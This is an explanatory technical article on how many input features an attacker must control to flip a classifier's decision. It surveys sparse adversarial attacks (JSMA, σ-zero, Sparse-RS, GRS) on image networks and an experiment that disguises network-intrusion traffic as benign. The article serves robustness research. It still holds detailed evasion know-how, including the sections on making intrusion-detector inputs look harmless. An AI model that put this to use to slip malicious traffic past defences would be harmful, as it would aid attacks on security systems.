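# How many input features an attacker must control to change a classifier's decision

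## Background: what it means to control a few features

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It might sort emails into spam and legitimate mail, photographs by the kind of object they show, or network connections into harmless traffic and various types of attack. It works from features, the individual variables that make up an input. A photograph's features are its pixels, while a network connection's features include packet counts, durations, port numbers and protocol fields. The classifier uses these features to compute a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. If there are only two classes, a single score is enough, and the decision depends on whether it is above or below a threshold, usually zero.

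The margin is the distance between the score and the value at which the decision changes. With many classes, it is usually the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a paper on attacks that alter a few pixels, uses this definition. The classifier is right while the margin is positive, and an attacker succeeds by pushing it below zero.

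An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier gets it wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies such attacks as "evasion" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Evasion alters the inputs to a trained model, whereas poisoning corrupts the data or parameters during training.

There are several ways to measure how much the attacker altered. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, write the attacker's task as a minimisation. For an input x, find the nearest x′ that the classifier c puts in a different class:

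minimise d(x, x′) subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x).

The answer depends heavily on the distance d. The L0 distance is the number of features that differ between x and x′, whatever the size of each change. L1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes, L2 is the straight-line distance, and L∞ is the size of the largest single change. Brightening every pixel of a photograph by one barely visible step gives a tiny L∞ distance and the greatest possible L0 distance, while turning one black pixel white does the opposite. Kantchelian and colleagues also allow each feature its own weight, so that the attacker minimises the total weight of the changed features instead of their number. This suits an attacker who can forge one field without effort but has to work to forge another.

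L0 distance counts the features an attacker changed, whereas the controllable set contains every feature the attacker is able to change. This set may be much smaller than the full set of input features. Work on images usually assumes that the attacker controls every pixel. Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, point out that an attacker cannot control some features of network traffic, such as round-trip times. They chose L0 partly for that reason, since counting features is a natural way to describe limited control.

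A flipping set for a given input is a set of features that can be changed in some permitted way to change the classifier's decision. An attack on that input is possible exactly when the attacker controls every feature in at least one flipping set.

### What the attacker knows

The attacker still has to find the flipping set, and how hard that is depends on what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, they know everything about it, including its architecture and parameters, and can compute the gradient, which shows how the score responds to a small change in each feature. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and see the outputs. NIST divides black-box attacks into score-based attacks, where the attacker receives the model's confidence scores, and decision-based attacks, where they receive only the final label. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of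 the model, such as its architecture but not its parameters.

An attacker who lacks full knowledge of the target model can also train a substitute, often on labels obtained by querying the target. The attacker then uses full knowledge of the substitute to craft adversarial examples and tries them on the target, which many of them also fool.

All of this affects the chance of finding a flipping set, sometimes by less than one might expect, but not which sets are flipping sets. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) tested a random search that used only scores and kept changes that improved the attack. They ran it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. By changing 50 of an image's 50,176 pixels, within 10,000 queries, the search made one network misclassify 98.2% of the test images. The better of the two white-box attacks they tested, also changing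 50 pixels, reached 87.0%. A white-box attacker could run the random search too, so the gap reflects the white-box attacks' poor search method rather than an advantage in knowing less about the network.

### Three questions and one example

"How many features does an attacker need?" can mean at least three things, depending on how the features are chosen. If the attacker studies each input and chooses features for it, the question is the smallest number that suffices to change the decision. If the attacker gets k features at random, the question is how often those k are enough. If the attacker controls the same features on every input, perhaps because they have taken over one sensor, the question is for what share of inputs they can change the decision.

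A toy classifier keeps these apart. It has six features, each either 0 or 1, and computes

score = 5x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆ − 5.5.

A positive score means "malicious", and the attacker wants a negative one. An input whose six features all equal 1 has a score of 12 − 5.5 = 6.5, which is also its margin. Setting a feature to 0 lowers the score by that feature's weight, so changing the six features can reduce it by at most 5, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, respectively.

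An attacker who can choose any features starts with the one that can reduce the margin most. Changing feature 1 reduces the margin by 5, to 1.5. Changing feature 2 as well brings the total reduction to 8, which is enough to flip the decision, so the smallest flipping set has two features. Choosing features in ranked order gives the exact minimum because the contributions of a linear classifier add up. This method does not work for neural networks in general. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) note in *σ-zero* that finding the true minimum is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

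Now suppose that chance decides which features the attacker gets. The attacker still chooses what to do with them, and only the membership of the set is random. With six features it is easy to check every case:

| Features controlled | Possible sets | Sets that flip the decision | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 15 | 1 | 7% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 4 | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

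The only pair that succeeds is features 1 and 2. Among sets of three, the four that add a small feature to that pair succeed, as do the six that combine feature 1 with two small ones, which take off a total of 7. Each of those six is a minimal flipping set because removing any member breaks it, even though a smaller flipping set exists. The only sets of four that fail are the five without feature 1, which take off at most 6. Every set of five succeeds, since even the one without feature 1 takes off 7. Two features are therefore enough for this input if the attacker has the right pair, but two random features nearly always fail. Sheatsley and colleagues also used random features when they found that five out of 41 gave an attacker roughly even odds, so their result does not mean that an attacker needs five.

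The question about a fixed set only makes sense over many inputs. The toy classifier has 64 possible inputs and calls 36 of them malicious. Give the attacker a single feature and weight those 36 equally:

- An attacker who picks the feature afresh for each input flips 31 of the 36. The other five need two features, and the all-ones input is among them.
- An attacker who always holds feature 1 flips 26.
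- An attacker who always holds feature 3 flips 4.
- An attacker with a random feature succeeds 22% of the time on average, the equivalent of 8 inputs out of 36.

Part of this ordering holds for any classifier and any k. Choosing features separately for each input works at least as well as using the best fixed set, because the attacker could always choose that set. The best fixed set works at least as well as the average over random sets, because a maximum is at least as large as an average. A fixed set chosen without care may do worse than that average, as feature 3 shows. A fixed set can also do poorly on one input but well overall. For example, controlling feature 1 alone fails on the all-ones input but flips the decision on 72% of the inputs classified as malicious.

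Some attacks fix in advance both which features to change and how to change them. NIST uses the term "universal perturbation" for a single change that an attacker can add to most inputs. The "adversarial sketches" of Sheatsley and colleagues are universal perturbations. Each sketch is a short list of features, with a fixed direction to push each one, and is applied to every connection. Sometimes a sketch of three features was enough to get over 80% of the test inputs misclassified. In the toy classifier, fixing the direction doesn't weaken the attack, because 0 is always the best value. In a neural network, the best direction for a feature can differ from one input to the next, so a fixed change may do worse than a fixed set of features whose values the attacker can adjust for each input.

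### Why counts from different papers are hard to compare

Even papers that ask the same question often count different things, most plainly in colour images, where each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) count a pixel once if any of the three changes, while an earlier attack they compare with theirs counts each channel separately, so one pixel can count as up to three. Both conventions are still in use. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, have 1,024 pixels each, but Cinà and colleagues treat each image as 3,072 separate inputs.

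Croce and colleagues call pixel and channel budgets "not directly comparable". They ran the same attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 24 pixels and with a budget of 24 channels. On one network, the error rate under attack was 85.7% with the pixel budget and 63.4% with the channel budget. On another, the rates were 81.0% and 38.3%. Each pixel has three channels, so the pixel attacker could change 72 values, three times as many as the channel attacker.

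Categories in tabular data can also make feature counts misleading. A neural network needs numerical inputs, so categories are usually one-hot encoded, which gives each possible value its own 0/1 column. An attacker who switches a connection from TCP to UDP makes one decision but changes two columns. Encoding also turns the 41 features of the intrusion-detection data used by Sheatsley and colleagues into 123 network inputs. Their random-control experiment draws from the 41 features, and when a category is off limits, so are all its columns. However, they report that one of their attacks altered an average of 3.39% of features, or about 4.18, and that percentage is correct only if the total is 123.

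*TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, reports that one-hot encoding "significantly impacts the sparsity" of the attacks, or how few features they change. Numbering the categories 1, 2, 3 would keep each categorical feature in a single column, but it would impose an order the categories don't have. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) uses one-hot encoding for that reason, despite the extra columns, and suggests distance measures designed for mixed data as an alternative.

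L0 doesn't limit the size of each change, but some attackers have to stay inconspicuous. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) show one photograph on which changing 0.04% of the pixels is enough if each may take any colour. An attack that limits how far each pixel may move changed 2.7% of the same photograph, nearly seventy times as many. This is only one example, but the toy classifier behaves the same way. If its features could take values between 0 and 1, and the attacker could move each only halfway, changing all six would reduce the margin of 6.5 by only 6, so no set of features would flip the decision.

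The number of features an attacker must control also depends on the goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular class. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed 8.5 pixels on average to reach the easiest wrong digit, 16 for one chosen at random and 33 for the hardest. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, it changed 48 pixels for any wrong class, 410 for a random one and 5,200 for the class the network considered least likely. If the goal isn't stated, the number of pixels needed to fool an ImageNet network could be off by a factor of a hundred.

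The same figures show that a larger number of pixels can be a smaller share of the image. The attacker had to change 48 pixels on ImageNet and 8.5 on the digits, but the ImageNet images in that test had 114 times as many pixels, so the share was about 0.05% for ImageNet and 1.1% for the digits. Current results follow the same pattern. The attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* changes ten pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, about 1% of it, and leaves an ordinary network correct on 0.1% of images. On ImageNet, it changes 50 pixels, or 0.1% of the image, and leaves an ordinary network correct on 3.3%.

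Finally, the number of features an attack changes depends on how good the attack is. Croce and Hein ran several L0 attacks on the same CIFAR-10 network. The median number of pixels changed was 2 for the best attack and 47 for the worst, with success rates above 99% for both. A successful attack shows that changing that many features is enough to flip the decision on that input, but a smaller set might also work, so each count is an upper bound on the number of features the attacker needs.

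## How attacks choose which features to change

Ranking the features by weight was enough for the toy classifier. In a neural network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on the values of the others, so an attack has to estimate which features matter, change some of them and estimate again.

### The saliency map attack

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, turned this into an algorithm, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA). Later attacks find much smaller sets, so its figures are now history, but several of them keep parts of its loop. JSMA is a targeted white-box attack. The attacker picks a class t that the network should output and repeats four steps:

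1. Compute the derivative of every class score with respect to every feature. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels and ten possible classes, this gives 7,840 numbers, a table known as the Jacobian.
2. Keep only the features that raise the score of class t and lower the scores of the other classes taken together.
3. Give each remaining feature a saliency, which is the product of those two effects.
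4. Change the features with the highest saliency, then return to step 1 unless the network now outputs t or the attack has reached its limit on changed features.

Write F_j for the score of class j, and let

a_i = ∂F_t/∂x_i and b_i = Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i.

The saliency of feature i is then

S_i = a_i · |b_i| if a_i > 0 and b_i < 0, and S_i = 0 otherwise.

This map is for increasing features; for decreasing them, the two signs swap. The map uses the scores the network computes just before converting them to probabilities. If it used probabilities instead, the second condition would be redundant, because probabilities add up to one and raising one always lowers the rest.

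In practice, very few single pixels pass both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues search for pairs. In their example, one pixel raises the target score by 5 but also raises the others by 0.1, and a second lowers the others by 6 but also lowers the target by 0.5. Each fails alone, but together they raise the target by 4.5 and lower the others by 5.9, so the pair passes. Searching pairs takes a lot of computation, because a digit has 306,936 of them and an ImageNet photograph with 50,176 pixels has about 1.26 billion, and the attack has to go through them again in every round. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a review of the field, describes the computation needed for large images as an important limitation of JSMA.

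On MNIST, the attack set each chosen pixel to full brightness and removed it from the list of candidates, so it never reversed a change. It stopped if it had not succeeded after changing 56 pairs of pixels, or 14.3% of the image. Papernot and colleagues chose that cap because raising it hardly improved the success rate. Volunteers also began to struggle at about that level, correctly naming 90% of the altered digits below it and 71% above it.

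Papernot and colleagues tried to turn each of 30,000 digits into each of the nine wrong digits, for 270,000 attempts. Their attack, which brightened pixels, succeeded in 97.10% of attempts, and the successful ones changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, about 32 out of 784. Darkening pixels instead succeeded only 64.7% of the time. The average change for darkening was slightly lower, at 3.62%, but it excludes the attempts that failed. Carlini and Wagner's later attack needed 16 pixels for a randomly chosen wrong digit, half as many as the brightening attack, though on a different network.

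JSMA uses more features than it needs partly because a derivative describes only small changes around the current input. For example, a classifier with score 1 − 2x₁x₂ gives a score of 1 when both features are 0. Changing either feature alone leaves the score at 1, but setting both to 1 lowers it to −1 and flips the decision. Both derivatives are zero at the starting point, so a saliency map gives no weight to either feature or to the pair. The Adaptive JSMA that Sheatsley and colleagues run on network traffic uses the same loop and has the same limitation.

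### Why a count is hard to minimise

JSMA ranks features and changes more of them until the classifier's decision changes. A good ranking may keep the total low, but JSMA doesn't minimise it directly. Doing so would be better, but gradient descent, the usual tool for training and attacking neural networks, can't minimise the number of changed features (the L0 count) because its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the count jumps. For example, if an attacker reduces the change to a pixel from 0.8 to 0.7, the count stays the same. It drops by one only when the pixel returns exactly to its original value.

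If the attacker can change only a fixed number of pixels, the allowed changes don't form a convex set. With a limit of ten pixels, for example, the midpoint between two allowed changes may alter twenty. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) give this non-convexity as the reason why ordinary projected gradient descent, which takes a gradient step and then moves back to the nearest allowed point, usually fails to find strong attacks with few pixels. The attacker also can't try every set of pixels, because a CIFAR-10 image has about 3 × 10²³ different sets of ten, before considering what colours to give them.

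The same problem arises whenever someone wants a solution with few non-zero entries, for example when choosing a portfolio of shares. *A Modified Exact Penalty Approach for General Constrained ℓ0-Sparse Optimization Problems* (Kanzow and Weiß, 2025) follows earlier work in dividing the methods into convex approximations, non-convex approximations and exact reformulations. The standard convex approximation replaces the count of non-zero entries with the L1 distance, which has a slope, but in many applications the result isn't sparse enough. A non-convex approximation uses a function that is smoother than the count but closer to it than the L1 distance is.

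Kanzow and Weiß reformulate the problem exactly. They give every entry x_i a partner variable y_i and require the product x_i · y_i to be zero, so y_i can differ from zero only where x_i is zero. A smooth penalty on y_i is larger by a fixed amount ρ at zero than at its minimum. Each non-zero entry therefore adds exactly ρ to the total, as it would in a count multiplied by ρ. This removes the count's jump at zero, but the product constraint is itself awkward to handle. Their test problems include attacks on neural networks.

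### Pruning, smoothing, masking and searching

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack starts by allowing every pixel to change, then rules out the pixels it doesn't need. It first finds an adversarial example with a small L2 distance, which may change pixels all over the image. It then multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient at that pixel to estimate roughly how much the change contributes, and freezes the pixels with the smallest products at their original values. It repeats these steps with the remaining pixels until it can no longer find an adversarial example.

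On the toy classifier's all-ones input, this attack would freeze the four small features and stop with features 1 and 2, the correct answer. But if a misleading gradient made it freeze feature 2 first, it would stop with feature 1 and two of the small features. That set is a minimal flipping set, but it has three features instead of two, and the attack can't improve on it because it never unfreezes a feature.

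Cinà and colleagues use a smooth stand-in for the count. If δ_i is the change to feature i, σ-zero replaces the number of non-zero changes with

Σ_i δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ), where σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.5 contributes 0.996 to this sum, and a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09. Because the sum has a slope, gradient descent can push small changes towards zero while it also lowers the margin. It rarely gets them to exactly zero, so after each step the attack sets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold rises while the image fools the network and falls while it doesn't. On one robust CIFAR-10 network, the full attack changed a median of 32 of the image's 3,072 values. When it used the sum without the threshold, it changed 3,070.

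Sparse-PGD, the attack by Zhong and Liu, separates where to change the image from how to change it. It writes the change as the product of a colour change for every pixel and a mask that is 1 for the k chosen pixels and 0 elsewhere. Gradient steps can't adjust a mask of zeros and ones, so the attack keeps a hidden score for each pixel, adjusts the scores by gradient and sets the mask to 1 for the k highest. One version of the attack updates colours only at the chosen pixels, so the colour changes stored for the other pixels never improve. A second version therefore updates the colours of all pixels, weighted by their hidden scores. Zhong and Liu found that the two versions complement each other and run both. When the mask stays the same for several steps without success, the attack draws new hidden scores at random.

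An attacker who sees only the model's outputs can't use any of these methods. The one-pixel attack instead uses evolutionary search, which maintains a population of candidate changes, varies them and keeps the more effective ones. Sparse-RS, the random search of Croce and colleagues, is simpler. It starts with k random pixels in random extreme colours, swaps some of them for others and keeps the new set only if it brings the image closer to misclassification. It swaps many pixels at first and fewer later on.

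It may seem surprising that such blind guessing works. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* includes a simple model that explains it. Suppose that 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, that each lowers the margin by the same amount, and that an attacker with 20 pixels needs ten helpful ones. An attacker who draws 20 fresh pixels each time succeeds at most about once in 70 million draws. Now let the attacker swap one pixel at a time and keep every improvement. With j helpful pixels already in a set of k, a swap improves matters if it removes one of the k − j useless pixels and adds one of the 50 − j helpful ones still outside. There are k(1,024 − k) possible swaps, so the expected wait for the next improvement is

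k(1,024 − k) / ((k − j)(50 − j)) steps.

For k = 20, the search takes 20 steps to find the first helpful pixel and 45 to find the tenth, or about 300 steps in total. It guesses blindly at each step, so nearly all of its efficiency comes from keeping the changes that help.

The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), adds the gradient to this scheme. It uses the gradient to make some pixels more likely candidates and to set their colours, but keeps a swap only if the network's actual output shows an improvement. When the researchers made GRS accept every swap instead, the attack failed on between 9 and 29 percentage points more of the images.

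### Current counts on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table shows the share of test images that networks still classify correctly under attack. The GRS figures come from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, with changes counted in pixels. The σ-zero figures come from Cinà and colleagues (ICLR 2025), with changes counted in single colour values, of which each pixel has three. "Robust" networks were trained against attacks that limit the size of the changes. The table does not include networks trained against few-pixel attacks.

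| Images | Networks | Attack | Attacker may change | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 standard | GRS | 5 pixels | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 standard | GRS | 10 pixels | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 standard | σ-zero | 24 values | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 robust | GRS | 20 pixels | 3.1% to 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 robust | σ-zero | 24 values | 18.6% to 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 robust | σ-zero | 50 values | 0.9% to 27.0% |
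| ImageNet | 1 standard | GRS | 20 pixels | 17.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 standard | GRS | 50 pixels | 3.3% |
| ImageNet | 1 standard | σ-zero | 24 values | 17.4% |
| ImageNet | 1 standard | σ-zero | 50 values | 4.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 robust | GRS | 20 pixels | 10.5% to 44.6% |
| ImageNet | 4 robust | GRS | 50 pixels | 4.0% to 26.4% |
| ImageNet | 5 robust | σ-zero | 24 values | 13.8% to 49.3% |
| ImageNet | 5 robust | σ-zero | 50 values | 7.2% to 34.9% |

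On CIFAR-10, robust training raises the number of features the attacker needs. The two most resistant networks in the σ-zero tests were the two trained against L1 attacks, which tend to concentrate their changes on a few values.

Some robust networks do worse than the standard one in the ImageNet rows because both papers count an image as broken if the network had already misclassified it before the attack. The robust network with the lowest GRS figures classifies only about 64% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, so more than a third count as broken before the attacker changes anything. The same effect distorts medians. Cinà and colleagues report a median of five changed values for the standard ImageNet network and three for one of the robust ones, but that robust network misclassifies about 37% of clean images, and each of those enters the median as zero. Counting only images that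 the network classifies correctly before the attack gives a better measure of how many features an attacker needs.

A difference remains for one robust model, an image transformer called XCiT. It still classified 44.6% of the ImageNet test images correctly after GRS changed 20 pixels in each, and 14.5% after GRS changed 100.

The pixel and value rows also can't be converted into each other by multiplying or dividing by three, because each attack tries to minimize the unit it counts. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks on single values keep the number of changed values low, while attacks on whole pixels keep the number of changed pixels low. When the GRS researchers limited σ-zero to 20 pixels on the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, it left 19% to 37% of images correctly classified, far more than GRS did. Part of that gap is presumably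 because σ-zero minimizes changed values, even though changing more values in an already changed pixel doesn't raise the pixel count.

### Picked, spread-out and random features

All these attacks choose features carefully, but the image experiments only partly show how much the choice matters.

In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested whether an attack has to concentrate its changes in a few input values. An L1 attack has a budget for the total change. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 4 can move four values across the full range, or 64 values by a sixteenth of it. Shirian and colleagues kept the budget and added a cap on the change to any single value. They ran three existing attacks on six combinations of standard network and dataset, 18 settings in total, and tightened the cap until the attack's success fell below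 95% of its uncapped level.

In all 18 settings, the attacks stayed above that line with a cap of 32/255 or tighter, and in two settings with a cap of 2/255, a change too small to see in a single pixel. At the chosen caps, they kept a median of 97% of their success. That figure follows in part from the rule for choosing the cap, so the tightness of the caps is the more informative result. The largest single change fell by a median of 80%. Effective support, which measures how many values share the change, nearly tripled. It is defined as

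(Σ|δ_i|)² / Σδ_i²

and equals n when n values change by the same amount.

So concentration is not essential on standard networks, but the changes were still far from evenly spread over the image. On one ImageNet network, at equal total change, the cap raised the median effective support from 215 values to 1,770, which is still only about 1.2% of the 150,528 values in the image. The attack also still chose which values to change, and another experiment by Shirian and colleagues shows that this choice matters. They took finished attacks that had run without a cap and clipped the large changes. On CIFAR-10, one attack then succeeded on 47% of images, compared with 92% when the cap applied from the start. For another, the figures were 4% and 92%. The values that were enough with large changes weren't enough with small ones, so the attack had to change others too.

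Results varied more across robust networks. On the two XCiT networks, one of the attacks fell below 95% of its original success under every cap tested, including the loosest, 64/255.

Spreading a change across more features makes an attack harder for someone who controls only part of the input. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) criticise the L0 count, the number of features changed, because it treats an unnoticeably small change the same as a large one. They prefer measures such as the Gini index, which describe how unevenly the change is distributed. These measures make sense if the attacker needs to avoid being noticed, but the L0 count is the right one if the attacker can alter only some features, as in the work of Sheatsley and colleagues.

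*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares gradient-guided and random choices by changing an earlier version of GRS to propose pixels uniformly at random, with everything else the same. In five CIFAR-10 tests, the random version left only 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points more images correctly classified. GreedyPixel, which ranks pixels by saliency on the unaltered image and never revises the order, did much worse than Sparse-RS, which draws pixels at random and checks the result. With five pixels, GreedyPixel left a standard CIFAR-10 network correct on 61.1% of images, compared with 6.8% for Sparse-RS. With ten pixels, the figures were 36.8% and 0.1%.

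A saliency ranking is thus a much weaker guide than the term suggests. Partway through attacks on one robust ImageNet network, the researchers examined the 0.1% of unused pixels with the highest predicted benefit. According to the gradient, adding one of these pixels to the attack should have lowered the margin by 0.08 on average, but it raised the margin by 0.05, which would have moved the input further from a changed decision. The gradient is reliable only for small changes, and changing a pixel completely is a large one.

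Random pixels are not nearly as good as chosen ones, even though Sparse-RS draws its candidates at random. It throws most of them away, so the final set is highly selected. An attacker who must use 20 random pixels has the equivalent of a single draw in the model above, where the odds were one in 70 million. That number depends on the model's assumptions, and real images are less tidy, but searching at random still has an advantage over being limited to one random set.

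On tabular data, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, rank features by SHAP score, which measures how much a feature contributes to a prediction, averaged over combinations of the other features. Their attack has access only to the model's final label. It picks the next feature to change with probability proportional to its SHAP score and continues until the label changes. Then it searches for the point where the label flips and moves features back towards their original values for as long as the label stays wrong. Against models ranging from logistic regression to transformers, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, and always on two of the five datasets, typically within three to eight steps.

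These results are limited evidence of how many features an attacker must change. Several steps can change the same feature, so the number of steps can exceed the number of features changed. The attack also minimises a distance that gives more weight to changes in features with high SHAP scores, which does not necessarily minimise the number of features changed. The success rate alone doesn't show how much the ranking contributed, and measuring that would require running the same attack with the features in random order.

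In two of the datasets, changing a feature can also change the correct label. If the model's decision changes to match, the altered input isn't an adversarial example. One dataset contains finished games of tic-tac-toe, with the nine squares as features and whether X has won as the label. The other, Balance-Scale, has four features, the weight and distance on each side of a scale, which determine exactly which way it tips.

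### Why an attack gives only an upper limit

If an attack flips the decision by changing 12 features, the smallest set that can flip it has at most 12. If the same attack fails with 11, 11 may still be enough, because a different set of 11 might work, or the same 11 with different values. Proving that 12 is the minimum requires ruling out every combination of values for every set of 11. Kantchelian and colleagues can do this for ensembles of decision trees, whose structure allows an exact solution, but a large neural network has too many sets to check one by one.

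Published counts therefore fall when someone develops a better attack, even though the network hasn't changed. Cinà and colleagues ran several attacks on the same L1-trained CIFAR-10 network. Six of them succeeded on almost every image, with medians of 800, 75, 52, 51, 34 and 32 changed values. Someone who had only the weakest of these attacks would have estimated a median at least 25 times too high. The lowest median came from σ-zero, and the experiment doesn't show how far below it the true median lies.

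Even the strongest attack misses some sets of features that weaker attacks find. On ImageNet, with 50 pixels, the XCiT network stayed correct on 28.4% of images against the three attacks that made up the previous standard test, and on 26.4% against GRS alone. It stayed correct on 23.4% when an image counted as broken if any of the four attacks broke it. Results also depend on the attack's random start. With five pixels, the earlier version of GRS left a standard CIFAR-10 network correct on 5.8% of images. Adding a second run from a different random start, and counting success in either run, reduced that to 4.6%.

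Counts are most misleading for networks that happen to resist one kind of search. One CIFAR-10 network trained against Sparse-PGD classified 75% of images correctly under a 20-pixel Sparse-PGD attack, but only 35% under a 20-pixel attack by Sparse-RS, which ignores the gradient. For at least 40% of images, then, changing at most 20 pixels could flip the decision, but Sparse-PGD failed to find those pixels.

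## Giving the attacker random features: the intrusion-detection experiment

The attacks described so far search the whole input for the features that work best, but an attacker on a real network may not be able to choose which features to change. Sheatsley and colleagues drew features at random, let their attack change only those, and counted how often it still worked. With five features out of 41, it succeeded about half the time. It is easy to read too much into this result, because quite different kinds of weakness can produce it.

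### The data and the detector

The experiment uses NSL-KDD, an improved version of a dataset from a 1999 competition. Each record describes one network connection with 41 features. Some are basic facts, such as the connection's duration, protocol, service (web, file transfer, chat and so on) and number of bytes sent. Others come from the content of the connection, such as the number of failed logins, or summarise recent traffic, such as the number of connections in the past two seconds. Every record belongs to one of five classes: benign, denial of service, probing for weak points, "remote to local" (an outsider gains access to a machine) and "user to root" (an ordinary user gains full control of one).

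Sheatsley and colleagues fed the 123 encoded columns into a small neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, which classified about 77% of the test connections correctly. Other researchers had reported similar accuracy for networks of this kind on the same data. In one run, the network classified 2,532 (39%) of the 6,416 attack connections in the test data as benign before anyone had altered them.

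### Adaptive JSMA

The original saliency map attack either raises features or lowers them, depending on a setting the attacker fixes in advance. Adaptive JSMA considers both directions in every round, so it can raise one feature and lower the next. Sheatsley and colleagues found that considering both directions improved the success rate.

After each change, a second routine checks the record against the rules of network traffic. *SoK* (2023), a review of attacks on intrusion detection, warns that methods that change few features but set their values freely mostly produce harmless or impossible traffic. In an example from *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (2022), one such attack gave a single connection two destination ports, 80 and 88.

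Sheatsley and colleagues learn the rules from the training data. They allow a feature with a protocol if at least one record contains both. Suppose the attack switches a UDP connection's service from TFTP to FTP, which runs only over TCP. The routine then changes the protocol to TCP and zeroes every column that TCP doesn't allow. These extra changes count towards the total.

### When the attacker picks the features

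The attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, could change any feature, and tried to make the 3,884 attack connections it had caught look benign. This succeeded on at least 99% of the denial-of-service, probing and remote-to-local connections, and changed an average of 4.18 of the 123 columns. *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, the 2022 journal version of the paper by Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues, gives a success rate of only 3.99% for user-to-root attacks. That looks like a misprint for 99%, since the earlier version labels the classes by number and user-to-root is class 3.

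In nearly every record it altered, the attack set the service to IRC, a chat protocol, and raised the count of accessed files. Most training records with those values are benign, so the network had apparently learned to associate them with harmless traffic. Sheatsley and colleagues think this skew partly explains why so few changes are enough. A real attacker may be unable to exploit it. Someone attacking a web server, for example, can't switch the connection to IRC and still reach the server.

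The researchers used this pattern to build adversarial sketches, which make the same changes to every connection. They counted how often the attack had changed each column and in which direction, built each sketch from the most frequently changed columns, and tested it on the other half of the test data. A six-column sketch produced a misclassification rate of 100% on all five networks they had trained.

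The rate of over 80% for some three-column sketches may overstate their effect. For Adaptive JSMA, the researchers left out attacks that the network already called benign, but they don't say whether they did so for the sketches. If they counted those attacks as successes, and the network already called 39% of attacks benign, a rate of 80% would mean that the sketch changed the network's decision on about two thirds of the attacks the network had caught.

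Both methods also worked, to varying degrees, on models the attacker had not studied. The researchers had trained each of the five networks on a separate fifth of the training data. They took the altered records that fooled one network and tried them on the other four, and on four other kinds of model. The success rates depended on which network the attacker had studied, so the table shows them as ranges.

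| Model under attack | Adaptive JSMA | Sketch of six columns |
|---|---|---|
| Another of the five neural networks | 51% to 93% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 24% to 49% | 65% to 98% |
| Support vector machine | 34% to 55% | 82% to 93% |
| Decision tree | 25% to 41% | 16% to 50% |
| k-nearest neighbours | 17% to 44% | 19% to 59% |

Adaptive JSMA stops as soon as the decision changes, so its records lie just inside the benign side of the network's boundary. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that this is why a model with a slightly different boundary often still classifies them correctly. A sketch makes all its changes even if the first few were enough, which may be why it transfers better to most of the models.

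### When chance picks the features

The random test answers the objection that the attack might work only by altering the features that make a connection malicious, which would make the connection harmless. Testing this directly would require deciding which features each kind of network attack depends on. Sheatsley and colleagues instead froze features at random and checked whether the attack could still succeed without changing them.

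They trained a new network on the full training set and chose the test records that it classified most confidently, measured by the gap between the probability of the correct class and the combined probability of the others. They wanted 100 records from each of the four attack classes, but the network had classified only 17 remote-to-local records correctly, so they had 317 records instead of 400.

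Next, they chose the features to freeze, from one feature up to all 41. If a given number allowed no more than 1,500 different sets, they used every set, and otherwise they drew 1,500 at random. This gives

41 + 820 + (36 × 1,500) + 820 + 41 + 1 = 55,723 sets.

They ran Adaptive JSMA on all 317 records for each set, without letting it select the frozen features. The paper reports 17,664,191 crafted adversarial examples, but this is exactly 55,723 sets × 317 records, so it must be the number of attempts. These attempts include 317 with every feature frozen, which can't succeed.

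As the attacker controlled fewer features, the success rate began to fall at about 12 and was slightly under 50% at five. Although the 1,500 sets tested are 0.2% of the 749,398 possible sets of five, they are enough to estimate the average success rate well. If the researchers drew the sets uniformly, the standard error of that estimate is at most 1.3 percentage points.

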